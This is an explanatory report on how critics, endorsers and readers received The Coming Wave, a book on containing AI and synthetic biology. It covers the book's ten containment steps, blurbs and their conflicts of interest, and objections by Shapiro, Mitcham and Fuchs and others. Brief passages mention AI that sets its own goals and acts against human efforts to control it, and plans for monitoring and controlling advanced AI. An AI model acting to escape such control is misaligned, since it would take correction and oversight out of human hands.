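# How The Coming Wave by Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar Was Received, 2023 to 2024

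## What does The Coming Wave argue, and what does it mean by containment?

*The Coming Wave* is a 2023 book about artificial intelligence (AI) and synthetic biology, the design and engineering of organisms and genetic material. Mustafa Suleyman, a British AI entrepreneur, wrote it with Michael Bhaskar, a British writer and publisher. They argue that these technologies will spread faster than societies can learn to control them, but that societies must still find a way to do so. They call this control "containment."

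Suleyman had spent more than a decade building the technology he was warning about. He dropped out of Oxford to help start a telephone counselling service, worked on human rights policy for the Mayor of London, and in 2010 founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg to reproduce human intelligence in software. Google bought the company in 2014. Suleyman ran DeepMind's applied AI work, moved to a policy job at Google, and left in 2022 to found Inflection AI with Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours' *Mustafa Suleyman on getting Washington and Silicon Valley to tame AI* in the week the book was published, said Inflection had over a billion dollars in funding and was building one of the world's largest supercomputers. In March 2024 Suleyman became head of Microsoft AI. Critics would later hold it against him that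 he was both building the technology and warning about it.

Crown published the book in the United States on 5 September 2023 (Random House, 2023), and the British edition followed on 7 September (Penguin Australia, 2023). The book became a bestseller and reached the shortlist for the Financial Times business book prize.

OpenAI had released ChatGPT a little over nine months before the book came out. According to Lawfare, the chatbot had alerted policymakers to the danger of concentrated power and of AI being used to help with disinformation, cyberattacks and perhaps biological weapons. The European Union had advanced a draft AI law in June 2023, and in the week after the book's release the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, hosted the heads of the largest technology companies in Washington to discuss regulation, Fortune (2023) reported. In GZERO Media's *Can we govern AI before it’s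 too late*, the political scientist Ian Bremmer recalled that no world leader he met a year earlier brought up AI, and that now they all did.

### The argument

Suleyman and Bhaskar begin their case in *The Coming Wave* with history, treating it as close to a law that a foundational technology gets cheaper and easier to use, and then spreads everywhere. They use "wave" to mean the worldwide spread of a generation of technology around a new general-purpose invention. In *Containment for AI*, a Foreign Affairs essay, Suleyman (2024) gives the example of printing. Europe had one press in the 1440s and around 1,000 fifty years later.

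Societies have tried to refuse new technologies. P2P Foundation's *Technological Containtment*, a digest of the book, lists resistance to the printing press, the crossbow and the flying shuttle, along with the broader rejection of foreign technology by Tokugawa Japan in the seventeenth century and by China's Qianlong emperor in the eighteenth. None of these efforts worked in the long run. Nuclear weapons are the obvious counterexample, since no one has used them in war since 1945 and arsenals are well below their 1980s peak. Suleyman calls them "a very partial and uneasy exception" because thousands of warheads remain deployed, more states keep trying to build them, and the record of accidents and close calls is long.

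The spread of technology matters more because inventors can't foresee what people will do with their inventions. Suleyman (2025) gives examples in *From the Page*, an excerpt from the book's third chapter. Edison meant the phonograph to record people's thoughts for posterity and was horrified when most customers wanted music. The makers of refrigerators did not intend to damage the ozone layer. The book calls this combination of wide spread and unforeseeable effects the containment problem.

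The next step is that AI and synthetic biology make this old problem worse. Four features do the work:

- Asymmetry: a small group, or one cheap device, can do damage that once took an army. A drone swarm against conventional forces is one example.
- Hyper-evolution: the technologies improve very fast, partly because design work moves into software. The cost of sequencing a human genome fell from $1 billion in 2003 to under $1,000 in 2022.
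- Omni-use: a nuclear weapon has one purpose, but an AI model has countless uses, so it is hard to block the bad ones without losing the good ones.
- Autonomy: the systems increasingly act without a person's approval, in ways their designers can't always predict.

Suleyman's most alarming illustration comes from a seminar he attended shortly before the COVID-19 pandemic. A professor he does not name showed that a DNA synthesiser small enough for a garage bench cost a few tens of thousands of dollars, and concluded that a single person probably already had the means to kill a billion people. Suleyman himself is more guarded, writing that each catastrophe may be unlikely but that the possible harm is large enough to demand urgent attention. He is bolder about the speed of progress, and in 2023 expected AI to reach human-level performance across a very wide range of tasks within three years.

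Suleyman and Bhaskar think incentives rule out everyone agreeing to stop developing the technology. Governments want the strategic lead, and China has an explicit plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Companies want the money. In his chapter-by-chapter summary, also titled *The Coming Wave*, Wally Boston highlights the accounting firm PwC's forecast that AI would add $15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2030. Scientists publish openly, and no central authority decides what they work on.

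The nation-state is the one institution that might hold such technologies in check, but Suleyman and Bhaskar think it is in poor shape to do so. Under what they call the grand bargain, citizens grant the state a monopoly on force and expect order and public services in return, including protection from the side effects of new technology. Trust in that bargain is already weak. Cyberattacks, deepfakes and leaks from biological laboratories would weaken it further, and so would mass job losses, which cut tax receipts just when more people need welfare. Giant companies and authoritarian governments would gain power, but so would small groups able to run their own affairs outside the state, much as Hezbollah does in Lebanon.

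The Coming Wave then sets out what it calls "the dilemma". If access stays open, someone will eventually cause a catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic. If governments try to prevent that by watching everyone constantly, they will build a dystopia. Giving up the technologies would also fail, because Suleyman and Bhaskar hold that stagnant societies lose the capacity to solve their problems and tend to collapse. The "narrow path" is a balance of openness and closure that avoids both catastrophe and the surveillance state. They think the odds of staying on it fall as the technology gets cheaper and more powerful.

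Suleyman attributes the fact that so few people had prepared for any of this to "pessimism aversion," the tendency, strongest among elites, to look away from alarming conclusions. Some years after founding DeepMind, he told a dozen leading technology founders and executives that AI could destroy jobs and privacy. He ended with a still from *The Simpsons* of a mob with clubs and torches and said, "The pitchforks are coming." They responded with blank stares and reasons not to worry. At the DNA seminar, people squirmed, insisted that some safeguard must exist, and then went out to dinner, where Suleyman too chatted as normal. He also lists reasoned objections to his case (change is slower than he thinks, institutions are sturdier, past doomsayers were wrong) and says he remains open to refutation.

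The Coming Wave focuses mainly on what people will do with these tools and the disruption that follows when the tools are everywhere. It gives little space to a superintelligence that escapes human control. Suleyman told 80,000 Hours that this was deliberate, because national security officials respond to talk of misuse, whereas talk of superintelligence had led many policymakers to dismiss the subject as speculation. He also disagreed that training a larger model is dangerous in itself. In his view "the primary threat to the nation-state is the proliferation of power." He guessed that AI acting on its own against human efforts to control it was about ten years off, and said that the ability to set its own goals without oversight and the ability to rewrite and retrain itself would bring it closer. But he said the problem needed ten times as many researchers.

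### From "not possible" to "must be possible"

The opening chapter is titled "Containment Is Not Possible", and Chapter 13 is titled "Containment Must Be Possible". The titles contradict each other less than they seem to, because the first is a forecast and the second is a demand. The forecast is that, given the incentives and how technologies have always spread, no one should expect this wave to go differently, though Suleyman hedges by writing that containment is impossible "on the face of it". The demand is that if catastrophe, surveillance and stagnation are all intolerable, people have to make containment work, however poor the odds.

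Both statements appear together in the last lines of chapter 1. In *AI's Wave*, a summer 2024 review in Issues in Science and Technology, Carl Mitcham and Lukas Fuchs estimate that three-fourths of the book supports the "not possible" thesis, with reminders of the other along the way. The demand for containment does not follow from the forecast that it is not possible, nor is it evidence that containment can succeed. Suleyman concedes this when he writes that the situation needs answers no one yet has, and that he would like nothing more than to be wrong about the difficulty. Reviewers disputed whether his proposals would make containment possible.

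### What containment means

The book's glossary defines containment as the ability to monitor, restrict, control and possibly close down technologies. In the third chapter, Suleyman extends this to every stage of development and deployment, and says that it sometimes means keeping a technology from spreading in the first place. Elsewhere, the book uses the word for the technical, cultural, legal and political mechanisms that reinforce one another and together keep society in control of technology.

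Containment is broader than regulation. In *AI can be an extraordinary force for good*, an extract he published with the book, Suleyman (2023) calls regulation essential but insufficient. He argues that laws don't stop accidents or determined bad actors, remove the financial rewards, or ease a government's fear of falling behind its rivals. Every country wants both to restrain the technology and to own it, and he sees no way to reconcile these aims through law alone.

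For many readers, "containment" recalls the Cold War, when the American diplomat George Kennan proposed to contain the Soviet Union through military, economic and cultural pressure. Suleyman told Axios (*AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman*, 2023) that keeping control of AI will take the same kind of long-range plan, though he does not see technology as a Soviet-style adversary. In his Foreign Affairs essay, he wrote that Kennan wanted a balance of power between rival states, while the aim of technological containment is a balance of power between humans and their tools.

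Suleyman pictures containment as guardrails that are strong enough, in theory, to stop a runaway catastrophe. He does not mean sealing off a single AI system so that it cannot affect the outside world, though he allows that rogue malware or a dangerous pathogen might need that kind of confinement.

How strong they must be depends on the technology, and he offers nine questions for judging how containable one is. Some concern the technology itself: whether it is general or specific, how fast its price is falling, whether it can act without oversight, and whether it favours attack or defence. Others concern its surroundings. Governments could ban CFCs, the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer, partly because cheaper and safer substitutes existed. Countries lose little by giving up chemical weapons because the weapons bring limited advantage, whereas a lead in AI brings a great deal. AI's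 dependence on advanced chips makes it easier to contain, at least for a while, because the chips require rare and highly concentrated materials, machines and knowledge.

### The ten steps

In the final chapter, Suleyman and Bhaskar lay out ten steps as concentric circles that start with code and DNA and widen to treaties and the general public.

1. Technical safety. They want an "Apollo program" for AI safety and biosafety, and a compulsory share of leading developers' research devoted to safety. Gervet, a reader who published notes on the book, gives the share as about 20%.
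2. Audits. Outsiders should be able to verify that safety measures work. In biology, this means screening all synthesised DNA.
3. Choke points. Advanced AI depends on chips from Nvidia, which TSMC manufactures in Taiwan with equipment from the Dutch firm ASML. Export controls at such points could slow development and buy time for regulators and defensive technology.
4. Makers. Critics should join in building the technology, since Suleyman thinks that writing oversight frameworks and opinion pieces achieves too little.
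5. Businesses. Companies need legal forms that tie profit to a social purpose. Suleyman had tried this himself. He told 80,000 Hours about a plan to spin DeepMind out as a "global interest company" with a duty to consider everyone its decisions affected, which Google's parent company dropped after a separate Google ethics board fell apart within a week.
6. Governments. States should build technology themselves, hire well-paid technical staff and license the most powerful AI systems. Suleyman's model, he told Axios, is aviation, where strict licensing has made aircraft extremely safe.
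7. Alliances. Countries should negotiate an equivalent of the nuclear treaty for these technologies, with common limits that cross borders.
8. Culture. Developers should disclose failures promptly so that others can learn from them, and researchers should resist the rush to publish.
9. Movements. Ordinary people should press for all of this. Writers on technology like to say that "we" can fix its problems, but Mitcham and Fuchs quote Suleyman's admission that "there is no functional 'we' here". His answer is to build one.
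10. Coherence. The other nine have to reinforce one another, because a patchwork of competing programmes would leave gaps.

The last step returns to the narrow path. Societies would have to stay on it indefinitely, and a single misstep could make them fall. They would also have to limit who may have certain knowledge and tools. In a passage that the P2P Foundation reproduces, Suleyman accepts that this amounts to real censorship, possibly across national borders, and that some people will see it, perhaps rightly, as American hegemony. He writes that he is not always sure where the balance lies, but he firmly believes that "complete openness will push humanity off the narrow path".

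## Who praised the book, and for what?

Most of the praise was for the book's warning and for Suleyman as the person giving it. Favourable reviewers liked that someone who had built AI was frightened by it and could explain why in plain language. They said less about whether the book's ten proposed steps would work.

The earliest reviews came from two American trade magazines, which assess books for booksellers and librarians. Publishers Weekly ran its review on 14 July 2023, nearly two months before release, and called the book a "shrewd debut" and a "sober take" on the perils of AI. Its reviewer enjoyed the anecdotes about other companies, such as those trying to connect computers directly to the brain, but found that Suleyman's account of DeepMind's achievements could "come across as self-serving." The reviewer also presented regulation as Suleyman's key to avoiding dystopia, which simplifies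 his view that regulation is essential but insufficient.

Kirkus Reviews gave the book a star, its mark for books of exceptional merit. Its reviewer granted that Suleyman might seem a strange person to write about the dangers of AI, but said he is fearful precisely because he is an expert. The reviewer highlighted the scenario of a disgruntled individual using off-the-shelf AI to make an unstoppable virus, and saw a culture of caution among AI developers as the key step. Two short, friendly reviews therefore differed on what the book mainly recommends, perhaps because Suleyman and Bhaskar ask for ten things.

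The historian Niall Ferguson was more enthusiastic. Penguin Random House quotes his praise from Bloomberg, where he called the book "dazzling" and "brilliant" and told readers tired of hype and doom-mongering that this is the one "you cannot afford not to read." The quoted praise doesn't show which arguments persuaded him. Ferguson was already interested in the danger of AI, and five months before the book came out he had discussed the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's fear of a machine that is more intelligent than people and cares nothing for them, in *The Aliens Have Landed, and We Created Them* (Ferguson, 2023).

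### Where the publisher's quotations come from

The publishers also quote the Financial Times, The Economist and The New York Times. The first two quotes come from year-end lists, as Penguin Australia notes. The Financial Times recommended the book as "a good place to start" for anyone confused by the furore over AI.

The Economist (2023) included the book in its list, published on 1 December. Its one-sentence entry first discloses that Suleyman sits on the board of the magazine's parent company, then praises "a cogent look" at what AI could do for the economy and society and at the risks of misuse and surveillance. The publisher prints only the praise, leaving out the disclosure.

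Prospect (2023), also in a year-end list, placed the book "among the most insightful" of the many new titles on AI, then pointed readers who wanted a "broader and slightly more hopeful prognosis" to *Power and Progress* by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson. The publisher omits that recommendation when it quotes Prospect.

The New York Times line is harder to trace to its source because the 2025 paperback prints it without an author, title or date. It does not appear in Mattu (2023) or in *What are we unleashing?*, a reprint of the interview Suleyman gave the paper's DealBook section that September. The line calls the book a "sweeping look" at AI and other technologies and Suleyman "intimately familiar" with the companies and people involved. This supports his knowledge of the industry but doesn't address whether he is right about containment.

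The Kirkus review is the clearest case of a quotation losing its context. On the book's website, *Praise for The Coming Wave* quotes the magazine as saying that Suleyman "states his case with clarity and authority." In the full review, that sentence begins with "Nonetheless" because the previous one warns that any of his proposals "would be extremely difficult to implement", as Suleyman admits. The cut removes the reviewer's main reservation, though it doesn't reverse the verdict, and publishers often trim reviews this way.

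Some of the newspaper praise does reflect longer reviews. Noah Giansiracusa's review in The Washington Post, for example, was largely favourable.

### The Financial Times prize

The Financial Times and the asset manager Schroders included *The Coming Wave* on the shortlist for their Business Book of the Year Award, announced on 21 September 2023 (Somers, 2023, *Financial Times Book of the Year Shortlist*). The book had been out in the United States for sixteen days. The award goes to the book with the "most compelling and enjoyable insight into modern business issues" (Schroders, 2023), so a place on the shortlist reflects how interesting and readable the judges found a book at least as much as whether they found its argument sound.

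There were five rivals:

- *Material World*, by Ed Conway, on six raw materials that modern life depends on
- *Right Kind of Wrong*, by Amy Edmondson, on learning from failure
- *How Big Things Get Done*, by Bent Flyvbjerg and Dan Gardner, on why large projects overrun
- *Elon Musk*, by Walter Isaacson
- *Cobalt Red*, by Siddharth Kara, on cobalt mining in the Congo

Nine judges chose the six from more than 500 entries. Roula Khalaf, the editor of the Financial Times, chaired the panel, and its members included Mitchell Baker, the chief executive of Mozilla. Khalaf called the shortlist as a whole "exceptionally well researched and reported".

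Andrew Hill, the Financial Times writer who organises the prize but did not judge it, said more about the book itself. Interviewed by Roell (2023) in *The Best Business Books of 2023*, he said he had expected no books on generative AI that year, because ChatGPT had appeared only the previous November. He said that Suleyman and Bhaskar discuss the new technologies alongside the Industrial Revolution and the Luddites, and that they also emphasise the benefits, including longer and better lives. But overall he saw the book as "a warning". He recalled that Suleyman had set out to write an optimistic book but grew more pessimistic along the way, ending with the "anguished idea" of trying to contain the uncontainable. Hill "didn't come out of this book whistling a happy tune", though he thought it could help people avoid the worst case.

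Edmondson's *Right Kind of Wrong* won. The winner was due £30,000 and each of the other shortlisted books £10,000. According to Hill, Edmondson found that the hospital teams that admitted to the most errors were the most successful, because they could then correct them. In his eighth step, Suleyman asks AI developers to be similarly open about their errors.

### Bill Gates's two endorsements

Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, endorsed the book twice, more than a year apart. In the first endorsement, a blurb for the book's publication in 2023, he called AI "an incredibly exciting opportunity" that people should approach thoughtfully, and the book "an excellent guide for navigating unprecedented times." The cover of the 2025 paperback shortens the blurb to "Excellent."

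The second endorsement was much stronger. On 4 December 2024, Gates included the book with three other works of nonfiction in the holiday reading list on his blog, Gates Notes. He wrote that it gave "the best explanation I've seen yet" of how AI and advances such as gene editing will reshape society (Schaub, 2024), and that it was "the best book to read" for anyone trying to understand the rise of AI (Hetzner, 2024). In a longer review posted the same day, he called it "the book I recommend more than any other on AI", including to heads of state.

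Gates praised the book partly because Suleyman had been at DeepMind when its program AlphaGo beat the world's best players of the board game Go, and because he knew the history of science well enough to draw parallels across centuries. For Gates, the book stood out because it describes AI as converging with gene editing and DNA synthesis. He thought most coverage had missed this by writing only about AI.

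Gates then set out three risks of his own. The first is the speed of economic disruption, which could reach white-collar jobs that automation had spared. The second is the control problem, the difficulty of keeping AI systems aligned with human values as they advance. The third is that AI makes bad actors more capable of launching cyberattacks or building biological weapons.

He introduces containment when discussing the third risk, then calls it "foundational to everything else" because he thinks solving it first would create the stability and trust needed to deal with the rest. He gives little argument for this. Keeping AI away from terrorists would not save an accountant's job or make an AI system's goals any safer. The claim is more plausible under the book's broad definition of containment, which applies no matter who uses the technology.

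Gates is also more pessimistic than Suleyman about one means of containment. He writes that the development of AI and biotechnology is "nearly impossible to detect or monitor" and needs little infrastructure. If he is right, Suleyman's third step, which relies on choke points in the supply of chips, would achieve little. Gates takes a more favorable view than Suleyman of past containment, writing that physical security and strict access controls could contain nuclear weapons.

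Gates is kind but noncommittal about the book's proposals. He finds the agenda "appropriately ambitious", says it is hardly fair to complain that Suleyman hasn't solved the problem single-handedly, and acknowledges that readers may wonder whether people can do all this in time. He might press a button that would slow everything down for 30 or 40 years, but he is sure no such button exists. He is enthusiastic about the book's account of the problem but offers little evidence that its solutions would work.

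Gates had business ties to Suleyman. By December 2024 Suleyman was running Microsoft's AI division. Gates mentions this in his review but leaves out his own link to the company, which most readers would have known about. When Suleyman's previous company, Inflection, announced a $1.3 billion funding round in June 2023, it named Gates among the lead investors, along with Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, who also wrote a blurb for the book.

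Gates's recommendation brought the book a second round of press in January 2025, some of which focused on jobs. CNBC introduced his favourite AI book as one that "predicts" AI will change what most jobs look like within five years. A repost of that coverage, *‘One of the most important books on AI ever written’*, connects the forecast to a 2023 study by the consulting firm McKinsey that Suleyman cites, so the prediction has a basis in the book. But Suleyman and Bhaskar treat job losses as one of several pressures on the nation-state. Gates had given no five-year timetable, and he had called containment, not employment, the biggest challenge. Khan (2025), in *If you could read one book on AI to understand the future*, stayed closer to Gates's recommendation. He also opened with Gates, but recommended the book as a guide to AI, synthetic biology and quantum computing together.

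### Sales and readers

*The Coming Wave* sold well, though its run on the main American bestseller list was short. It entered *New York Times Hardcover Nonfiction Bestsellers* (2023) at number 5 on 24 September, based on its first five days of sales. It fell to number 11 the next week, then dropped off the list. It returned once, at number 10, apparently in late January 2024. According to the Bestseller Observatory, a site that compiles the newspaper's data, it spent three weeks on the list in all. It was also a Sunday Times bestseller in Britain. The British and American publishers together claim places on ten book-of-the-year lists, and Random House also says the book won the Inc. Non-Obvious Book Award.

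Readers on Goodreads, a book-rating site, liked the book but were less enthusiastic than Ferguson. In January 2026 the book had about 14,700 ratings there, averaging 3.8 out of 5. About 65% were four or five stars, 27% were three, and 8% were lower. Because people choose whether to rate a book, these figures describe engaged readers rather than the public.

The written reviews on Goodreads help to explain the middling scores. Morgan Blackledge gave the book five stars and found Suleyman very convincing on the danger, but "much much less" so on how to contain it. Graeme Newell enjoyed the storytelling and the lack of jargon, but thought the solutions "a tad too idealistic". Laurent Franckx, by contrast, found the containment framework in the last chapters worth reading, but complained that the book should have been an essay.

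None of these numbers, including sales, measure how many readers the book persuaded. A reviewer on GreaterWrong, a site that mirrors forums where people discuss AI risk, guessed that "maybe 2%" of readers would change their minds, because many would expect hype and would not look closely enough to see why Suleyman was excited.

### What the endorsements can show

The book's website lists dozens of other admirers, including former prime ministers Ehud Barak of Israel and Kevin Rudd of Australia, as well as Al Gore, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Their endorsements are good evidence that Suleyman could reach people with influence over governments, and that they were willing to be associated with his warning. This counts a little against his idea of pessimism aversion, since members of the elite publicly praised an alarming book, though writing a blurb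 takes far less effort than acting on the book's warning.

The endorsements are poor evidence that the book's argument is correct, because publishers choose which ones to print and a few sentences are too short to test a proposal. The endorsers also disagree about what the book offers. Harari credits it with "practical solutions", while the MIT researcher Andrew McAfee admires Suleyman for knowing that there is "no simple three-point plan". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist known for his work on controlling advanced AI, recommends it as a road map for keeping power over "entities far more powerful than ourselves", a problem to which Suleyman and Bhaskar deliberately give little space. The most informative blurb may be from Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist who works on one of the book's two main technologies. He accurately describes the book's dilemma as choosing a course between "accessible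 catastrophe" and "omnipresent surveillance".

Several endorsers knew Suleyman professionally. Reid Hoffman, who called the book the best analysis yet of what AI means for humanity, had co-founded Inflection with him. The law professor Jack Goldsmith wrote a blurb and then interviewed him for Lawfare on publication day. Meghan O'Sullivan endorsed the book as director of Harvard's Belfer Center, where Ferguson has a fellowship and Suleyman, according to the book's website, is a senior fellow. These ties make the endorsements less independent of one another than the long list suggests, though they don't make the praise insincere. In Issues in Science and Technology, Mitcham and Fuchs called the book "much endorsed and promoted" but "ultimately unsatisfying."

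## Did reviewers think containment could work?

Most reviewers doubted that containment could work. Those who examined the book's ten steps most closely called them unenforceable, too costly or a bad fit for the problem, and some also questioned whether the danger justified so much effort. In a few of these objections, reviewers overlooked things that Suleyman and Bhaskar wrote. Other objections are sound, and events since 2023 have strengthened some of them.

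### Is the spread of technology inevitable?

In Issues in Science and Technology, Mitcham and Fuchs write that historians of technology would call the wave metaphor "simplistic". They don't explain why, but one problem is that a wave arrives whatever people do. Suleyman and Bhaskar open their first chapter with flood myths and tsunamis, "unstoppable, uncontrollable, uncontainable", and soon afterwards describe expansion as "the inherent nature of technology." Read literally, this is technological determinism, the view that technology drives history and societies can do little to choose its course, and if that were true, the book's ten steps would be pointless.

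Suleyman rejects determinism elsewhere in the book. In the same chapter, he says that when technology damages a society, the failure "isn't intrinsic to technology" and depends on how people govern and use it. In the chapter on the containment problem, he writes that decisions made at the source "can still shape outcomes." His explanation of why technology spreads isn't determinist either. He attributes the spread to profit, rivalry between states and open research, and people can in principle change those incentives.

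Suleyman sounded more fatalistic when Wiblin asked him in an interview for 80,000 Hours whether his own company was speeding up a dangerous race. He replied that the whole ecosystem "defaults to production" and that the models would be no less likely to be built if he stayed out. This is compatible with believing in containment if restraint by one company achieves nothing but rules that bind all of them could achieve a lot. The book argues roughly this, though its wave metaphor obscures the argument.

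Suleyman treats the spread of foundational technologies as almost a law, but the evidence is weaker than he suggests. People call a technology foundational largely because it spread, so his sample leaves out many inventions that societies abandoned or kept in limited use. The history supports a strong tendency, which leaves more room for containment than a law would.

Khooshabeh and Underwood (2025), a cognitive scientist and an army colonel who reviewed the book for the American military journal Joint Force Quarterly, think Suleyman is "spot on" about the containment problem but too attached to the nation-state as the solution. They argue that states compete because of a political order that people chose and could change. Since no single state can contain tools that almost anyone may eventually use, they think states would have to give up some power to cooperate, with a world government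 as the most extreme option. This criticism is a little unfair, because Suleyman's seventh step toward containment is international alliances. But he does treat rivalry between states as close to fixed when he explains why containment looks impossible, even though the treaty he proposes depends on that rivalry being negotiable.

### Would AI stall, or would society restrain it?

The Guardian published the most detailed criticism of the proposals the day after the book came out in Britain. In *The Coming Wave by Mustafa Suleyman review* (2023), Scott Shapiro, a professor of law and philosophy at Yale, found Suleyman compelling on the technology's promise and danger but his proposals "unfortunately not reassuring".

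Shapiro first questioned the pace of change. AI research has gone through "winters", when early promise faded and funding dried up, and he said that Suleyman disregards the possibility of another, which would give societies time to adapt. Suleyman does list "just another turn of the hype cycle" among the objections he expects, but he replies only by describing pessimism aversion, the tendency to dismiss bleak predictions. That might explain why someone expects a winter, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

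There was no AI winter, and AI kept improving up to December 2026. In September of that year, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quoted Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, as saying that models "are getting superhuman in many of their capabilities". Altman sells these models, but the direction of progress is not in dispute. Suleyman has turned out to be right that AI would keep improving, even though he hardly argued for it.

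Shapiro also thought ordinary law and custom would slow the worst abuses. In 2018 a Chinese scientist revealed that he had edited the genes of twin girls. A court sent him to prison for three years, scientists and the public condemned him, and no similar reports had followed. The European Union was preparing to ban some uses of AI, such as facial recognition in public places.

The example shows that people can enforce a norm against a scientist who announces what he has done. It is weaker evidence that they could stop someone who builds a pathogen in secret and doesn't care about prison or reputation, the person Suleyman worries about most. In the extract he published with the book, Suleyman adds that regulators can only write rules for what they anticipate. His example is the EU's AI Act, which critics attacked both for overreaching and for not going far enough, and which he expected to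 leave gaps. He also reports that Western defence insiders believe China regulates civilian AI strictly but places no meaningful limits on its military work.

Later events partly support both Shapiro and Suleyman. The EU passed the AI Act, as Shapiro expected, but in July 2026 The National Law Review reported that an amendment had postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 and August 2028. In the United States, ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, a 2026 policy paper from an advocacy group, reports that California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most advanced AI. In June 2026 the Trump administration effectively restricted the deployment of Anthropic's most powerful models, the Mythos class, and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time. Governments have therefore been more willing to intervene than Suleyman expected, though not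 consistently. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), which compares American state bills with rules abroad, found that lawmakers still disagree about key definitions and what the rules should cover.

### Who would make companies and states comply?

Suleyman wants AI companies to spend 20% of their research budgets on safety. Shapiro objected that Suleyman never says why a company would divert that money from rushing out new products. This misreads the proposal, because Suleyman wants the law to set a minimum share. The figure was also not unusually high for the time. Insurance Journal (2023) reported in October that leading researchers, including three winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, had asked companies and governments to spend at least a third of their AI research funding on safety and ethical use.

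But the same objection applies to such a law, because someone has to persuade governments to pass it. ARI found that no law in force or proposed at the time required a developer's safety practices to deal adequately with the risks. Shapiro was right to expect little from companies left to themselves. ARI said that each of the three leading developers had walked back or worked around its own safety commitments over the previous two years.

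Shapiro also objected that Suleyman's proposed ban on AI in political advertising would violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech in the United States. Suleyman offered a milder version to 80,000 Hours, in which the large providers would forbid electioneering in their terms of service. This would not breach the First Amendment, which restrains the government rather than private companies. But he also wanted some of these commitments to become law, and Shapiro's objection applies to those.

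Shapiro's complaint about the proposed treaty is stronger. Suleyman calls for an international agreement against proliferation, but Shapiro found no indication of how anyone would enforce it. The book does suggest an "AI Audit Authority" to monitor what developers build, though an auditor that discovers a country has broken the rules has no power to make it stop.

Others have since done more of this work. Tim Fist, interviewed for the Center for Humane Technology's *We Need AI Treaties*, points out that countries could agree on a nuclear test ban because seismic monitoring let them check on one another. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo set out a deal that would begin with the United States and China. About 99% of the computing power relevant to AI sits in large data centres that countries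 could declare and inspect. The first monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data centre. If the deal collapsed, each side could destroy the other's newest computers, either through kill switches or because the machines were in a third country.

Washington and Beijing may never sign this, but it answers Shapiro's question and makes a treaty on the largest AI systems look less fanciful than it did in 2023. It does nothing about a DNA synthesiser in a garage, and Suleyman needs his treaty to cover biology too.

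### How much should a small chance count?

Shapiro's most important objection concerns tail risks, which are unlikely but extremely harmful outcomes. Suleyman imagines an engineered virus that spreads less easily than chickenpox, kills half the people it infects and causes more than a billion deaths within months. He accepts that such events are improbable. Shapiro asks why societies should then treat them as a clear and present danger and pay heavily to prevent them.

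The argument for containment depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how much the ten steps would reduce that risk. To illustrate with invented probabilities, a 1% chance of a billion deaths amounts to 10 million expected deaths, while a 0.01% chance amounts to 100,000. If containment removed a tenth of the risk, it would save a million expected lives in the first case, which would justify very large costs and some loss of freedom. In the second case it would save 10,000, which might justify screening DNA orders but hardly the whole programme.

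In the chapter that introduces tail risks, Suleyman and Bhaskar don't estimate how likely those risks are. They say only that even a slim chance "requires urgent attention," a test that almost any imaginable catastrophe would pass. Suleyman was slightly more specific when he told 80,000 Hours that he gave "a nontrivial percentage to some kind of existential threat over a decade," but he was talking about AI that acts on its own, and he didn't say what the percentage was.

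In Suleyman's defence, there is no scientific way to determine the odds of AI wiping out humanity, according to Axios, which notes that people in the industry trade personal guesses called "p(doom)". He could still have offered a range and shown how his conclusions change across it.

Suleyman could have given a better reply. In the same chapter he says that "sooner or later" a powerful generation of technology will lead to catastrophe or dystopia. This seems to contradict the claim that disasters are unlikely, but both can be true if the risk recurs. For example, a 1% annual chance of disaster adds up to about 40% over fifty years. A 0.01% annual chance adds up to only about 0.5%, so the argument depends on the size of the annual risk, which Suleyman doesn't give. Shapiro doesn't consider this reading.

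Shapiro argues that the "defining challenge of our era" is containing carbon, because climate change is already happening and July 2023 was the hottest on record. That is a good reason to spend money on climate change but not much of a reason to neglect AI, since governments can work on both, and ranking them would again require the missing probability.

Shapiro is more persuasive when he calls Suleyman "conveniently optimistic" for believing that AI will solve the climate emergency. Suleyman argues against abandoning AI partly because societies need it for problems such as climate change. If AI helps less than he hopes, societies would lose less by giving it up, which weakens one side of his dilemma.

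Shapiro then asks why, if AI can solve the climate problem, it can't solve containment too. He ends by suggesting, partly as a joke, that readers wait a few years and ask "ChatGPT-5, -6, or -7". AI might help engineers invent cheaper clean energy, which people would buy because it was cheaper, but containment requires governments and companies to give up advantages they want, and a clever plan doesn't change what they want. They would also have to trust advice from the kind of system they were trying to control. In a June 2026 interview with Reed (2026), a researcher whose nonprofit, Resolution, works on this problem said that the leading companies' plans for controlling superintelligence could succeed, but that nobody had a strong argument that they would. By then OpenAI had built GPT-5.6, and the American government responded by asking the company to hold it back.

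### Is AI safety like a moon landing?

Mitcham and Fuchs think Suleyman misjudges what kind of problem safety is when he proposes an Apollo programme for it as his first step. They borrow the economist Richard Nelson's contrast between "the moon and the ghetto", in which a country may be able to put a man on the moon and still fail to lift its own people out of poverty. The moon landing was very hard, but everyone agreed on the goal and could see when the engineers had reached it. Poverty is what planners call a wicked problem. People disagree about what causes it and what would count as solving it, and every attempted solution changes the situation. They put an international AI safety programme firmly in that category, even with unlimited money.

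*Book review*, a September 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, raises a similar doubt on technical grounds. The reviewer thinks a central programme could suit areas where researchers roughly agree on what they want, such as interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. In other areas, researchers don't yet know who is asking the right questions. For example, they disagree about how to give an AI system its goals. The leading method trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, and the reviewer expects it to suffice only if the problem is fairly easy. A central programme might lock in that method and discourage safer ones.

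Suleyman could reply that he means Apollo as a measure of money and effort, and that the other nine steps deal with politics, business and culture. That is a fair answer to Mitcham and Fuchs, who judge one step as if it were the whole plan. It doesn't answer the LessWrong objection, which is about how to organise the research. A government could meet that objection by funding many competing groups, though the result would look less like Apollo.

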